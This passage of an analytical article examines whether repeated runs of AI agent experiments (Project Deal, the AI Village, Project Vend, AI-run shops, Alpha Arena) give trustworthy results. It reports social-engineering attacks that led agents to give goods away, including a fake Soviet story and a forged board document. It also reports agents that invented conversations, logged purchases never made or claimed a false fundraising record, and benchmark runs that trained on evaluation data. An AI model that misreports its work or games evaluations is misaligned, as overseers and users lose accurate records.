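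Assuming a standard deviation of half the average isn't pessimistic, because the figures for Sonnet's five vending runs imply one of at least $1,580, or 71% of the average. Sonnet led o3-mini by $1,311. Detecting that lead reliably would have taken about a dozen runs of each model, even if o3-mini had earned the same amount every time. This is a rough figure, because the formula assumes that results cluster around an average and Sonnet's clearly didn't. But five runs were too few to settle the ranking at the top of the table.

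In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested such comparisons directly on a single, cheaper task. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. The score for each result was the chance that its program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent had never seen. They ran each of the six pairings of three scaffolds and two models 52 times. Scores within a pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the best and worst pairing averages were only 0.0095 apart. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimated that separating the agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model did better on average, but in comparisons of one run each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

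In the same study, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. An experimenter who runs an agent many times and publishes the best result is therefore more likely to publish a run that cheated than one who picks a run at random.

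Some tests give much steadier results. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools on visual tasks, repeated its full procedure three times for two models. The success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points, and the ranking never changed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs per agent would detect a two-point improvement and 36 would detect a one-point improvement. Each of their runs averages the results of 500 problems, so good and bad luck largely cancel. A month of running a shop is a single long problem, so there are no other results to offset a lucky or unlucky day.

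The arithmetic is different for failures, because the question is often whether something ever happens. An agent that fails with probability p in each run has a (1 − p)⁵ chance of completing five runs without failing. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 45%, so five clean runs are compatible with an agent that fails nearly half the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 clean runs, and ruling out one above 5% takes 59. Estimates from small samples are also imprecise when some runs do fail. Two of Sonnet's five vending runs lost money, which is consistent with any true rate from about 5% to 85%. One of o3-mini's five runs lost money, which is consistent with a range of about 1% to 72%, so these runs don't establish which model was more reliable.

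### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare experiment with real people and goods that was designed to include repeat runs. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. For one week the agents, with $100 each to spend, posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without human intervention. Afterwards people exchanged the goods.

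Anthropic ran four markets in parallel from the same interviews. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Anthropic wrote that it ran each kind of market twice to reduce the possibility that differences were only due to chance. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the results of all four before they learned which one was real.

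Opus agents did better on most objective measures. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Deals per person, with run effects | +2.11 | below 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
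| Selling price, 44 items that different models sold in the two mixed markets | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Selling price, all 782 deals | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Buying price, all 782 deals | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The estimate of 2.07 deals compares each participant with themselves across the two mixed markets, so a person with more desirable goods doesn't distort it. One of those markets might have been busier than the other for reasons unrelated to the models, so Anthropic added run effects, which are terms that account for anything that raised or lowered activity across a whole market. This changed the estimate only slightly, to 2.11.

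The price estimates rest mainly on the 161 items that sold more than once across the four markets, because the calculation compares each item's price in one market with its price in the others. For example, the same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Items that sold only once add almost nothing to the estimates. The median price was $12, so an average gain of two or three dollars is substantial. Anthropic cautions that agents chose their own deals, so these figures might overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was better at finding good opportunities.

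The two all-Opus markets are the best test of chance because they had the same people, goods, instructions and model. Employees could watch only one of them on Slack, but they couldn't intervene in either. Of the 782 deals reported, 364 took place in the mixed markets, which leaves 418 for the all-Opus pair. The real market closed 186, so the other must have closed 232, or 25% more. Counting each deal once for the buyer and once for the seller, that is a difference of 1.3 deals per person. The measured advantage of Opus over Haiku was about 2.1 deals per person.

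Anthropic's decision to mix the models within a market is therefore important. If it had compared one all-Opus market with one all-Haiku market, a gap of two deals per person could have been mostly luck. It is also unclear from the figures whether a market produces more trade overall when everyone has a stronger model. The all-Opus markets averaged 209 deals and the mixed ones 182, but the two all-Opus markets differed from each other by more than that. Opus and Haiku agents also competed for the same goods, so some of the extra deals that Opus users made may have been deals that Haiku users lost.

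The study also became known for finding that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is thinner. Average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. But only 28 participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When asked which market's results they preferred overall, 17 chose the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The split is also compatible with 40% to 78% of people preferring Opus, so the study could have missed a fairly strong preference. The finding that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect has the same weakness. Anthropic notes that other research on agents, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that prompting did matter.

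Running four markets controlled for some kinds of chance but not others. Each market had a new random order of turns, different opening messages and different early sales. The interviews happened only once, so if Claude misunderstood what somebody wanted, the mistake carried into all four markets. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, and some asked their agents to be nice because they were trading with colleagues they would meet at the exchange. A hundred more markets based on the same interviews would give a very precise estimate of what happens among these 69 people with these belongings, but would be no better a guide to trades between strangers, such as used car sales.

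### Many agents in one world

Project Deal has 69 people, 782 deals and four markets, and the right sample size depends on the claim. Agents in the same market aren't independent. When one buys a lamp, nobody else can, and the buyer has less money for everything else. If the deals had been independent, two markets averaging 209 deals would typically have differed by about 20. The two all-Opus markets differed by 46. One pair of markets is too few to be sure that this was more than luck, but a larger difference is expected when early deals influence later ones.

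Statisticians have a formula for the information lost in this way. Let ρ be the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between worlds, as opposed to between agents in the same world. Then m agents in one world are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents in one world are worth about five if ρ is 0.1, and fewer than two if ρ is 0.5. For a claim about the world as a whole, such as whether a town of agents keeps the peace or a market crashes, ρ is 1, because the world produces a single answer. Ten agents in one world are then one observation of that world. By the same reasoning, the AI Village's 27 agents are a single village when the claim is about how such groups organise themselves.

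Comparisons within a market can be more informative than comparisons between markets. Anthropic randomly assigned Opus or Haiku to people in the same market, so each mixed market contained dozens of comparisons between the two models. Two mixed markets could therefore give a fairly clear result about the models, even though two all-Opus markets revealed little about trade. The reported p-values are still probably somewhat too small. Anthropic's main estimates account for the correlation among each person's results, but competition also makes different people's results correlated, and four markets are too few to measure how strongly.

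Other teams count each whole run as one sample. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied groups of conversing models, with six independent runs of 200 rounds for each model, and compared the runs with one another. When it recalculated its measure of diversity using smaller subsets of the runs, the estimate became steadier with each run added. *Toolflation* (2026) ran 20 separate markets in which AI agents sell software tools to other agents, over three days in September 2026. Emergence World, by contrast, published "representative runs" as its evidence, and a reader can't tell from one such run how another would have gone.

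Project Deal could also have run more markets easily. Three of its four markets involved no exchange of goods, and after the interviews, each additional market needed only model time. With 20 all-Opus markets, Anthropic could have reported how much the number of deals varies by chance. Testing whether the results hold outside its own office would still require new people with new things to sell.

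## Audiences and websites that change between runs

Anthropic could repeat Project Deal's markets because it used the same interviews each time. Experimenters who send agents onto the open internet or into a real shop have no such fixed starting point. Websites redesign their pages and suspend accounts that look automated. The people who deal with an agent lose interest in it or learn its weaknesses. News of the first run also reaches participants in the second, and sometimes the models. These changes are easiest to see in the AI Village and Project Vend, which their makers ran more than once.

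### Websites that shut agents out

The Village's agents have run into barriers on ordinary websites since their first goal, a charity fundraiser in April 2025. OpenAI's o1 handled Reddit and began collecting karma, the points users earn for popular comments, so that it could later post in relevant forums. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, Reddit suspended the account as a bot before o1 could do so. The Claude agents refused to tick boxes labelled "I am not a robot".

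AI Digest keeps a dated log of the Village, with summaries by a Claude model that may contain errors. According to the log, Twitter suspended Gemini 2.5 Pro's account in June 2025 after the agent tweeted its own password while looking for technical help. In September the agents designed an experiment that needed responses from 126 human volunteers. They got 39, partly because CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, hampered recruitment. Anyone who repeated these goals a year later would face different rules and might find that a site had already banned some accounts.

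An agent's notes are a poor guide to whether a site has changed. During a week AI Digest had set aside for debates, agents spent much of their time documenting supposed platform bugs, 48% of which they could not reproduce. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in an online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the model had saved its earlier errors in its memory as system faults, so it expected the next misclick to be a fault too. If a repeat fails on a website, experimenters therefore need to try the site by hand before they blame it.

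Tests for web agents have the same problem, but it is easier to count there. Mind2Web, a set of tasks from 2023, uses stored copies of web pages, so every agent sees the same pages. Its 2025 successor, Online-Mind2Web, has agents carry out 300 tasks on 136 live websites. A live task expires when a shop stops selling the product, a site starts requiring a login for the form, or a date in the instructions passes.

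If 2% of the 300 tasks expire each month and nobody replaces them, about 235 will still work after a year. An agent that solves half of the working tasks would score 50% at the start and 39% a year later, with no change in its ability. A better agent that solves 60% of the working tasks would score 47% at that point, below the older agent's published 50%.

Test makers can delete or replace expired tasks, but then scores from different years come from different tests. It is safer to rerun the old agent on the same days as the new one, so that both use the same versions of the websites. This works only while the old model is available.

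### Two fundraisers for one village

The AI Village is the clearest case of an open-ended experiment that its makers repeated with a worse result. In April 2025, AI Digest asked four agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could. The agents ran for about two hours a day and finished after 38 days. They raised $1,984 in all, with $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

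Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the donations. It set up the donation page and a Twitter account, sent out a press release and hosted a question-and-answer session. Visitors could write to the agents in the group chat. One visitor helped by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it was trying to send a thank-you email to an address that did not exist, while others hindered the agents by getting them to make arcade games or teach mathematics in Spanish. The organisers also changed the team as better models came out, and by the 23rd day they had replaced every agent except Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

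AI Digest repeated the fundraiser in April 2026, for the Village's first anniversary. Tekofsky (2026) writes in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the organisers aimed to run the best current models for a similar number of hours. The new agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. They made a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos and two games, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, another summary by a Claude model. They raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total, from 17 donors.

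For part of that campaign the agents wrongly believed they had raised more than the previous year's run. On 10 April gemini-3-1-pro (2026) announced in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, a post from one agent's account, that the team had raised $235 from six people, beating the previous year's benchmark of $232, and asked for another $15 to reach a "stretch goal" of $250. The agents had taken the $232 from an inaccurate page made by one of the Village's Claude agents. A few days later a member of staff told them the real figure, and they raised their target to $2,000.

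The two campaigns differed in at least nine ways.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Changes to the team | GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced three of the four | Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days |
| Group chat | Open to visitors | Agents only |
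| Novelty | The first fundraiser run by AI agents | Many people already used agents at work |
| Main audience for promotion | People, mostly on Twitter | Other AI agents, on sites built for them |
| Messages to strangers | Press release and direct outreach | Only with staff approval |
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Total to beat | None | $232, corrected to $1,984 |
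| What the agents had just been doing | Nothing, as this was their first goal | A week of contact with agents outside the Village |

Tekofsky thinks donations dropped mainly because people were less excited to follow along, since viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. She attributes this partly to the closed chat and partly to fading novelty. Her explanation is plausible, and she knows the project better than any outsider, but several other explanations would also fit the two totals.

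One possible reason for the drop is which agent ended up on Twitter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of followers there in 2025, whereas GPT-5.4 gained barely ten in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote what Tekofsky considered the best marketing lines of the campaign, but posted them on a message board for AI agents, where there were few people to donate. The drop might have been smaller if GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had swapped jobs, and the setup did not determine which agent did which.

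The agents also spent much of their effort on sites where nobody had money to give. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Such sites barely existed in 2025, so the earlier agents could not have wasted time on them.

The rules for contacting people had also tightened after the mass emails of late 2025, and the 2026 team was banned from unsolicited outreach. During the campaign the staff added a tool for requesting exceptions, but a bug lost every request on its first day. The models added late probably mattered least. Kimi K2.6 had only days to work, and Tekofsky reports that it achieved nothing notable.

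Several of these causes also reinforce one another. Viewers have less reason to return if they can't write to the agents, and less reason to write if they are bored with agents. So even if researchers knew how large a drop each change would cause on its own, they couldn't add those drops to get the total.

Tekofsky dismisses the idea that the 2025 models were better fundraisers, and she is probably right. Her better evidence comes from other tasks in the Village where, unlike in the two fundraisers, old and new models can be compared side by side. Claude Opus 4.5 finished 15 matches in a chess tournament while Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished eight, and in another week it built 18 museum exhibits to Sonnet's eight. Each time, both models worked in the same week with the same websites, so changes in the world cannot explain those gaps.

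Luck among donors is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If people decide independently whether to give, and the standard deviation of gift sizes is about equal to the average gift, the total raised by a campaign with 17 donors would typically vary by about a third, or $175, between repeats. The drop from the 2025 total is more than eight times that amount. This calculation leaves out luck that affects many donors at once, such as a widely shared post, and one campaign per year isn't enough to estimate that effect.

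### Runs that would separate two of the causes

To estimate how much of the drop came from closing the chat and how much from fading novelty, AI Digest could recruit one audience from the Village's existing followers and another from people who had never watched an agent work, as a stand-in for the public of 2025. It could then run four fundraisers at the same time, one with the chat open and one with it closed for each audience, keeping the models, charity and other rules the same.

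| | Chat open | Chat closed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Fundraiser A | Fundraiser B |
| Existing followers | Fundraiser C | Fundraiser D |

The difference between C and D would measure the chat's effect on people who already know the Village, and the difference between B and D would measure the effect of novelty when the chat is closed. If A raised far more than the other three, the chat would matter mostly while the agents are new. Each audience would need its own link and donation page so that the four campaigns don't compete for the same money.

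With only one fundraiser of each kind, the result could still be due to chance. Suppose an open chat doubles donations from $500 to $1,000, and repeated campaigns have a standard deviation of $375. The formula from the previous section gives 16 × (375/500)² = 9 campaigns with the chat open and nine with it closed. Five of each of the four kinds would be enough, and could also detect a novelty effect of similar size. Twenty fundraisers is a lot, though AI Digest could run each one for a week. To test the effect of the models, the organisers would also have to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a close substitute beside the newer agents.

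AI Digest has made narrower comparisons of this sort. In August 2025 the agents competed to complete as many online games as possible. They told one another in the chat which games they were beating, and those that copied others scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the game it had found first. The organisers also gave a few Village goals to a single agent, and Tekofsky reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole group. The games are much easier to repeat than a fundraiser, because donors can tire of repeated appeals.

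### Project Vend with the customers it had

Boredom reduced the Village's income, but it seems to have helped Anthropic's shop. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office store under the nickname Claudius, and customers repeatedly persuaded it to give up profit. Claudius handed out discount codes when pressed, then let many other people cite those discounts to lower the prices it had already quoted them. After an employee asked why the shop offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Anthropic reported that the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

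The same weakness appeared across Andon Labs' wider set of office machines. By August 2025 the company had tried six models in seven machines, probably including Anthropic's own machine. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but Andon Labs wrote that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff stepped in regularly. One agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet announced a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own estimate, it had taken orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill, for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders.

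For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed nearly everything about the setup except its purpose:

- Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4.
- Claudius got software for tracking customers, a web browser, payment links that let it collect money before ordering, and a display of what each item had cost.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.
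- A manager agent named Seymour Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.
- Another agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and other branded goods.
- The shop gained a second machine in San Francisco, and one each in New York and London.

The results improved a lot, and Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. It mainly credits the mandatory checks and the research tools. This is an informed guess, because the team made the changes in overlapping steps and never ran the shop with just one of them removed. Anthropic also notes that there was no clean boundary between the phases.

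Discounts alone give a misleading picture of the manager agent's effect on the shop. After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period, and both cost the shop the entire sale. Seymour also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

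The customers had changed too. Anthropic observed that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals after months of trying, and that this helped. A shopkeeper that faces fewer attempts to win discounts will lose less money even if it is no harder to fool. Some employees had moved on to new tricks. An engineer got both agents to agree to buy onions for January at a price fixed in advance, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, and Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive.

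The New York and London machines ran the same software for new customers, so they could have been useful repeats. But Anthropic published profits for all locations combined, so outsiders can't tell whether the new sites did better or worse than San Francisco. The customers were also Anthropic employees, many of whom had presumably heard about the first shop.

On 31 March 2025, during the first phase, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's report on the second phase mentions no similar episode, although it describes Claudius and Seymour exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night. Anthropic never found out what set off the first episode, so nobody can recreate the conditions to test whether newer models would behave the same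 way.

### The same shop with new customers

Anthropic thought the novelty of trying to fool Claudius was wearing off for its staff, so it took both setups to people who hadn't yet tried. The shop went to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in mid-November 2025 for three weeks. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a starting balance of $1,000 and nearly 70 journalists in the chat, who haggled and requested products.

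When only a handful of people could write to the first setup, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, it refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and turned down requests for cigarettes. Then the Journal opened the chat to the newsroom. After more than 140 messages, one reporter convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. The head of data journalism then got it to stop charging altogether by citing an invented company rule. Claudius also bought the PlayStation, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

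A week later the Journal switched to the second setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash in charge. Claudius resumed charging and rejected requests for discounts. The reporter who had invented the Soviet story then forged a document in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making. Claudius told Seymour that the notes looked fabricated, and Seymour demanded proof. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

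The newsroom trial is the closest thing Project Vend has to an independent test, since Anthropic did not choose or control the customers. But it is a poor comparison of the two setups, because the journalists had a week of practice on the first before they met the second, so the second faced more skilled customers. The second setup could also place orders of up to $80 without a person's approval, while a journalist had to approve every purchase in the first. A fairer trial would put both machines in the newsroom at once and randomly assign each journalist to one of them, or give another newsroom the two setups in the opposite order.

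Across all these sites, one finding kept coming back and another did not.

| Site | Agent | Customers | Money | Customers talked it into losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | Lost money over time | Yes, often |
| Seven office machines, to August 2025 | Six models | Over 500 people at AI and related companies | No meaningful profit | Yes, often |
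| Anthropic, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Anthropic staff in three cities | Losing weeks largely gone | Yes, but less often |
| Journal, first setup | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Nearly 70 journalists | More than $1,000 in debt | Yes |
| Journal, second setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same journalists | Free goods again | Yes |

Customers talked the agent into bad deals at every site, with several models, so that finding has far more support than a single run could give it. The steady weekly losses of phase one did not recur in phase two. But that improvement was seen in Anthropic's offices, with Anthropic's customers, and customers in a newsroom reversed it within a few weeks. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation had filled the agent's memory, so that it lost track of its goals. If so, the losses depend on how much customers write as well as what they write, and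 any agent would look more capable in a quiet office.

Later customers had less success tricking the agents, although the tests were short. Ahead of a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to trick Vendo, a new agent from Andon Labs that was buying supplies for the event. One of them sent it a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues, and Vendo rejected it, Lichtenberg reported. It also refused requests for firearms and marijuana. But Claudius had refused to sell cigarettes in its first days in the Journal's newsroom, so these refusals are weak evidence that Vendo would resist a plea for a discount. When Vendo had dozens of requests at once, it recorded items as bought when they weren't, and it ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

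Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that after six months the original machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. The company could support these claims with a year of weekly accounts for each machine and accounts for a similar machine run by a person.

Reports of earlier shops may also affect later ones by entering the models' training data. Anthropic published its account of Claudius, including the tungsten cubes, in June 2025. A model trained on web pages from after that date might recognise the situation when a customer asks for a cube. Experimenters could check for this by questioning each model about Claudius before the run, and by opening some shops under conditions that don't resemble the published ones.

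### Shops open to the public

The next shops sold to strangers instead of colleagues and had too few customers. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with $100,000 and an agent named Luna, whose goal was to turn a profit. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

Publicity brought some of the first customers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes one man who came to test the system's limits. He tried, without success, to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out how Luna set its prices. Luna also noticed that a reporter was in the shop and displayed an enthusiastic note about it on its screen. Thirteen days after the opening, a post under Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, reported growing revenue but included the warning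 that "the novelty brings people in once".

By September that warning looked right. An SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, though plenty of people were passing by, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The balance had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. A clerk told another visitor that two people had come in during the first hour of the shift and neither had bought anything. The stock, which the SFGate reporter compared to white-elephant gifts, probably put people off too. The reporter also had to order a soda from Luna by telephone because the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it.

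*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it had written itself. The shop was still open on 2 December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) described it. Its screen showed the figure $26,247.21 and the name Claude Fable 5.2, a model released after the shop opened. If the figure was the remaining balance, the shop had lost about $34,000 in under three months, after losing $40,000 in its first five. If it was total sales, it is little guide to profit. Either way, a comparison of April with December would mix the effects of fading novelty and a change of model.

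Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent named Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks. Some customers were paying to take part in the experiment. One paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to hand out, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after it for three months, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. If the revenue figure includes both deals, they made up 27% of it.

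Landymore (2026), citing the Associated Press, reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of the spending was on startup costs. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that Mona's model costs matched or exceeded revenue on many days.

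The café averaged about $333 a day in its first two weeks, so ten purchases in a day would have to average $33 each to match that. Fading novelty must explain part of the fall in sales, but the season also changed from spring to a Swedish November. The café had permits for outdoor seating, so the colder weather may have reduced sales too. Comparing its sales with those of a nearby café run by people over the same months would help to separate the two effects.

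Both shops lost money, as Project Vend did in its first phase. Claudius had plenty of customers but gave goods away, while Luna and Mona had too few customers to cover their costs. The later experiments would count as successful replications if the finding were only that an AI-run shop loses money, even though their losses had a different cause.

The agents were more alike in how they lost track of their own decisions. Luna forgot its attendance policy, and Mona, in Stockholm, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Andon Labs' Hanna Petersson explained that Mona completely forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window. Vendo recorded purchases that it had not made. The three agents ran different businesses, and at least two of them used models from different companies, so long-running agents in general seem prone to this failure.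 However, all three came from Andon Labs and may share a scaffold that handles memory badly.

Outsiders may soon be able to check that. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. The company said it wanted to enable many more real-world experiments than it could run itself. Someone with access could open a shop with Andon Labs' software and their own customers, and someone else could open a similar shop with different software. If both agents forgot their orders, the scaffold would be a less likely cause.

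## Markets that change between runs

A shop that reopens next month can stock the same drinks at the same prices, even if its customers have changed, but a trading agent can't return to the same market. When one of Nof1's agents bought bitcoin on 19 October 2025, it paid about $108,000 a coin, and no later run will have that price with the same news and the same traders. Experimenters can repeat a trading run on new days, which changes the environment, or replay the old prices to a model whose training data may include what happened next.

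An agent's own orders can also move prices. Yu, Li and You (2025) simulated trades against live prices in *LiveTradeBench* and assumed that the orders would have had a negligible effect. That is reasonable for a small account buying Nvidia shares, but not for thousands of agents in a tiny market. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts, each run by a copy of the same Qwen model, that traded twelve memecoins (tokens with little or no practical use) for 21 days in early 2026. On 1 March, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within one hour. The tokens traded in automated pools, where each purchase raises the price for the next buyer, so many agents paid prices that other copies of the model had just pushed up. A repeat with 300 agents would face different prices, even on identical days.

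Spectators can also trade alongside the agents. Nof1's trading contest, Alpha Arena, published its wallet addresses, and outsiders could copy the models' trades as they happened, according to Blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*.

### Alpha Arena's two seasons

Season 1 of Alpha Arena ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025. Every two or three minutes, each of the six models received prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, but no news. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting that a price will rise or fall. These contracts allow leverage (bets larger than the money in the account).

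Nof1 had already run the contest several times in private. In the early trials the agents traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger bets and to write an exit plan for each one. Several models also misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, even with a note explaining the order, so Nof1 reversed the lists. The public season therefore tested a setup that Nof1 had tuned over unpublished runs. Nof1 reported that the rankings varied between runs but that some trading patterns persisted. For example, Qwen3 made the largest bets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on prices falling.

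Four of the six models lost money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek V3.1 with $10,489, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($5,799), Gemini 2.5 Pro ($5,445), Grok 4 ($4,208) and GPT-5 ($4,126). Their combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. The final figures vary slightly between reports. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, while ForkLog's balance implies 59%.

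The standings changed a lot during the season. On 20 October, DeepSeek and Grok 4 led with gains of more than 14%, according to Finbold's *Which AI trades crypto best* (2025). At another point, DeepSeek was up 46% and GPT-5 was down 75%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. DeepSeek finished the season up 5%, while Grok 4 finished down 58%.

Nof1's second contest, Season 1.5, began on 19 November 2025, according to the prediction-market site Struct, and ended on 3 December. Eight models traded US shares, according to CYSF's *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student study of the contest. The news site Aigazine puts the total stake at $320,000, which works out to four $10,000 accounts per model. Each model's four accounts traded under different versions of the rules, with names such as Monk Mode and Max Leverage.

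| | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 days | 14 days |
| Market | Futures on six cryptocurrencies | US shares |
| Models | Six | Eight |
| Accounts | One per model | Four per model, under different rules |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $5,953 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $5,940 |
| OpenAI's model | GPT-5: $4,126 | GPT-5.1: $8,912 |
| Best model from xAI | Grok 4: $4,208 | Grok 4.20: $11,139 |

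The Season 1.5 balances that Aigazine reported shortly after the close appear to be averages over each model's four accounts. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the only models to make money in Season 1, each lost about 40% in Season 1.5. The winner, Grok 4.20, was the only model to finish in profit, according to Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*.

Most of Grok 4.20's profit came from a single account, which finished with $14,673. Its other three gained 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48% in a snapshot published by Aigazine. If Nof1 had entered the model only once, as in Season 1, the result could have been anything from roughly break-even to a 47% gain. DeepSeek's rank depends even more on the scoring method. In another Aigazine snapshot, its best account held $12,890, which ranked it second by best account, but its accounts lost heavily on average. Since each model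 had only one account per version of the rules, nobody can tell how much of these gaps came from the rules rather than luck.

Most models lost money in both seasons, so that finding held when the market changed. The ranking of the models changed, but this was a poor test of whether it depends on the market, because Nof1 had also changed the season's length and rules, replaced two of the six original models and added two others.

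A real second season of Alpha Arena might have helped. In autumn 2025 Nof1 wrote that it was close to finalising Season 2, with an improved prompt and more statistical rigour, but no report of that season seems to have appeared by late November 2026. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (新浪网, 2026), a review on the Chinese portal Sina dated 27 November, nevertheless refers to Alpha Arena's "two seasons" in its title.

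### How much of a 17-day return is chance

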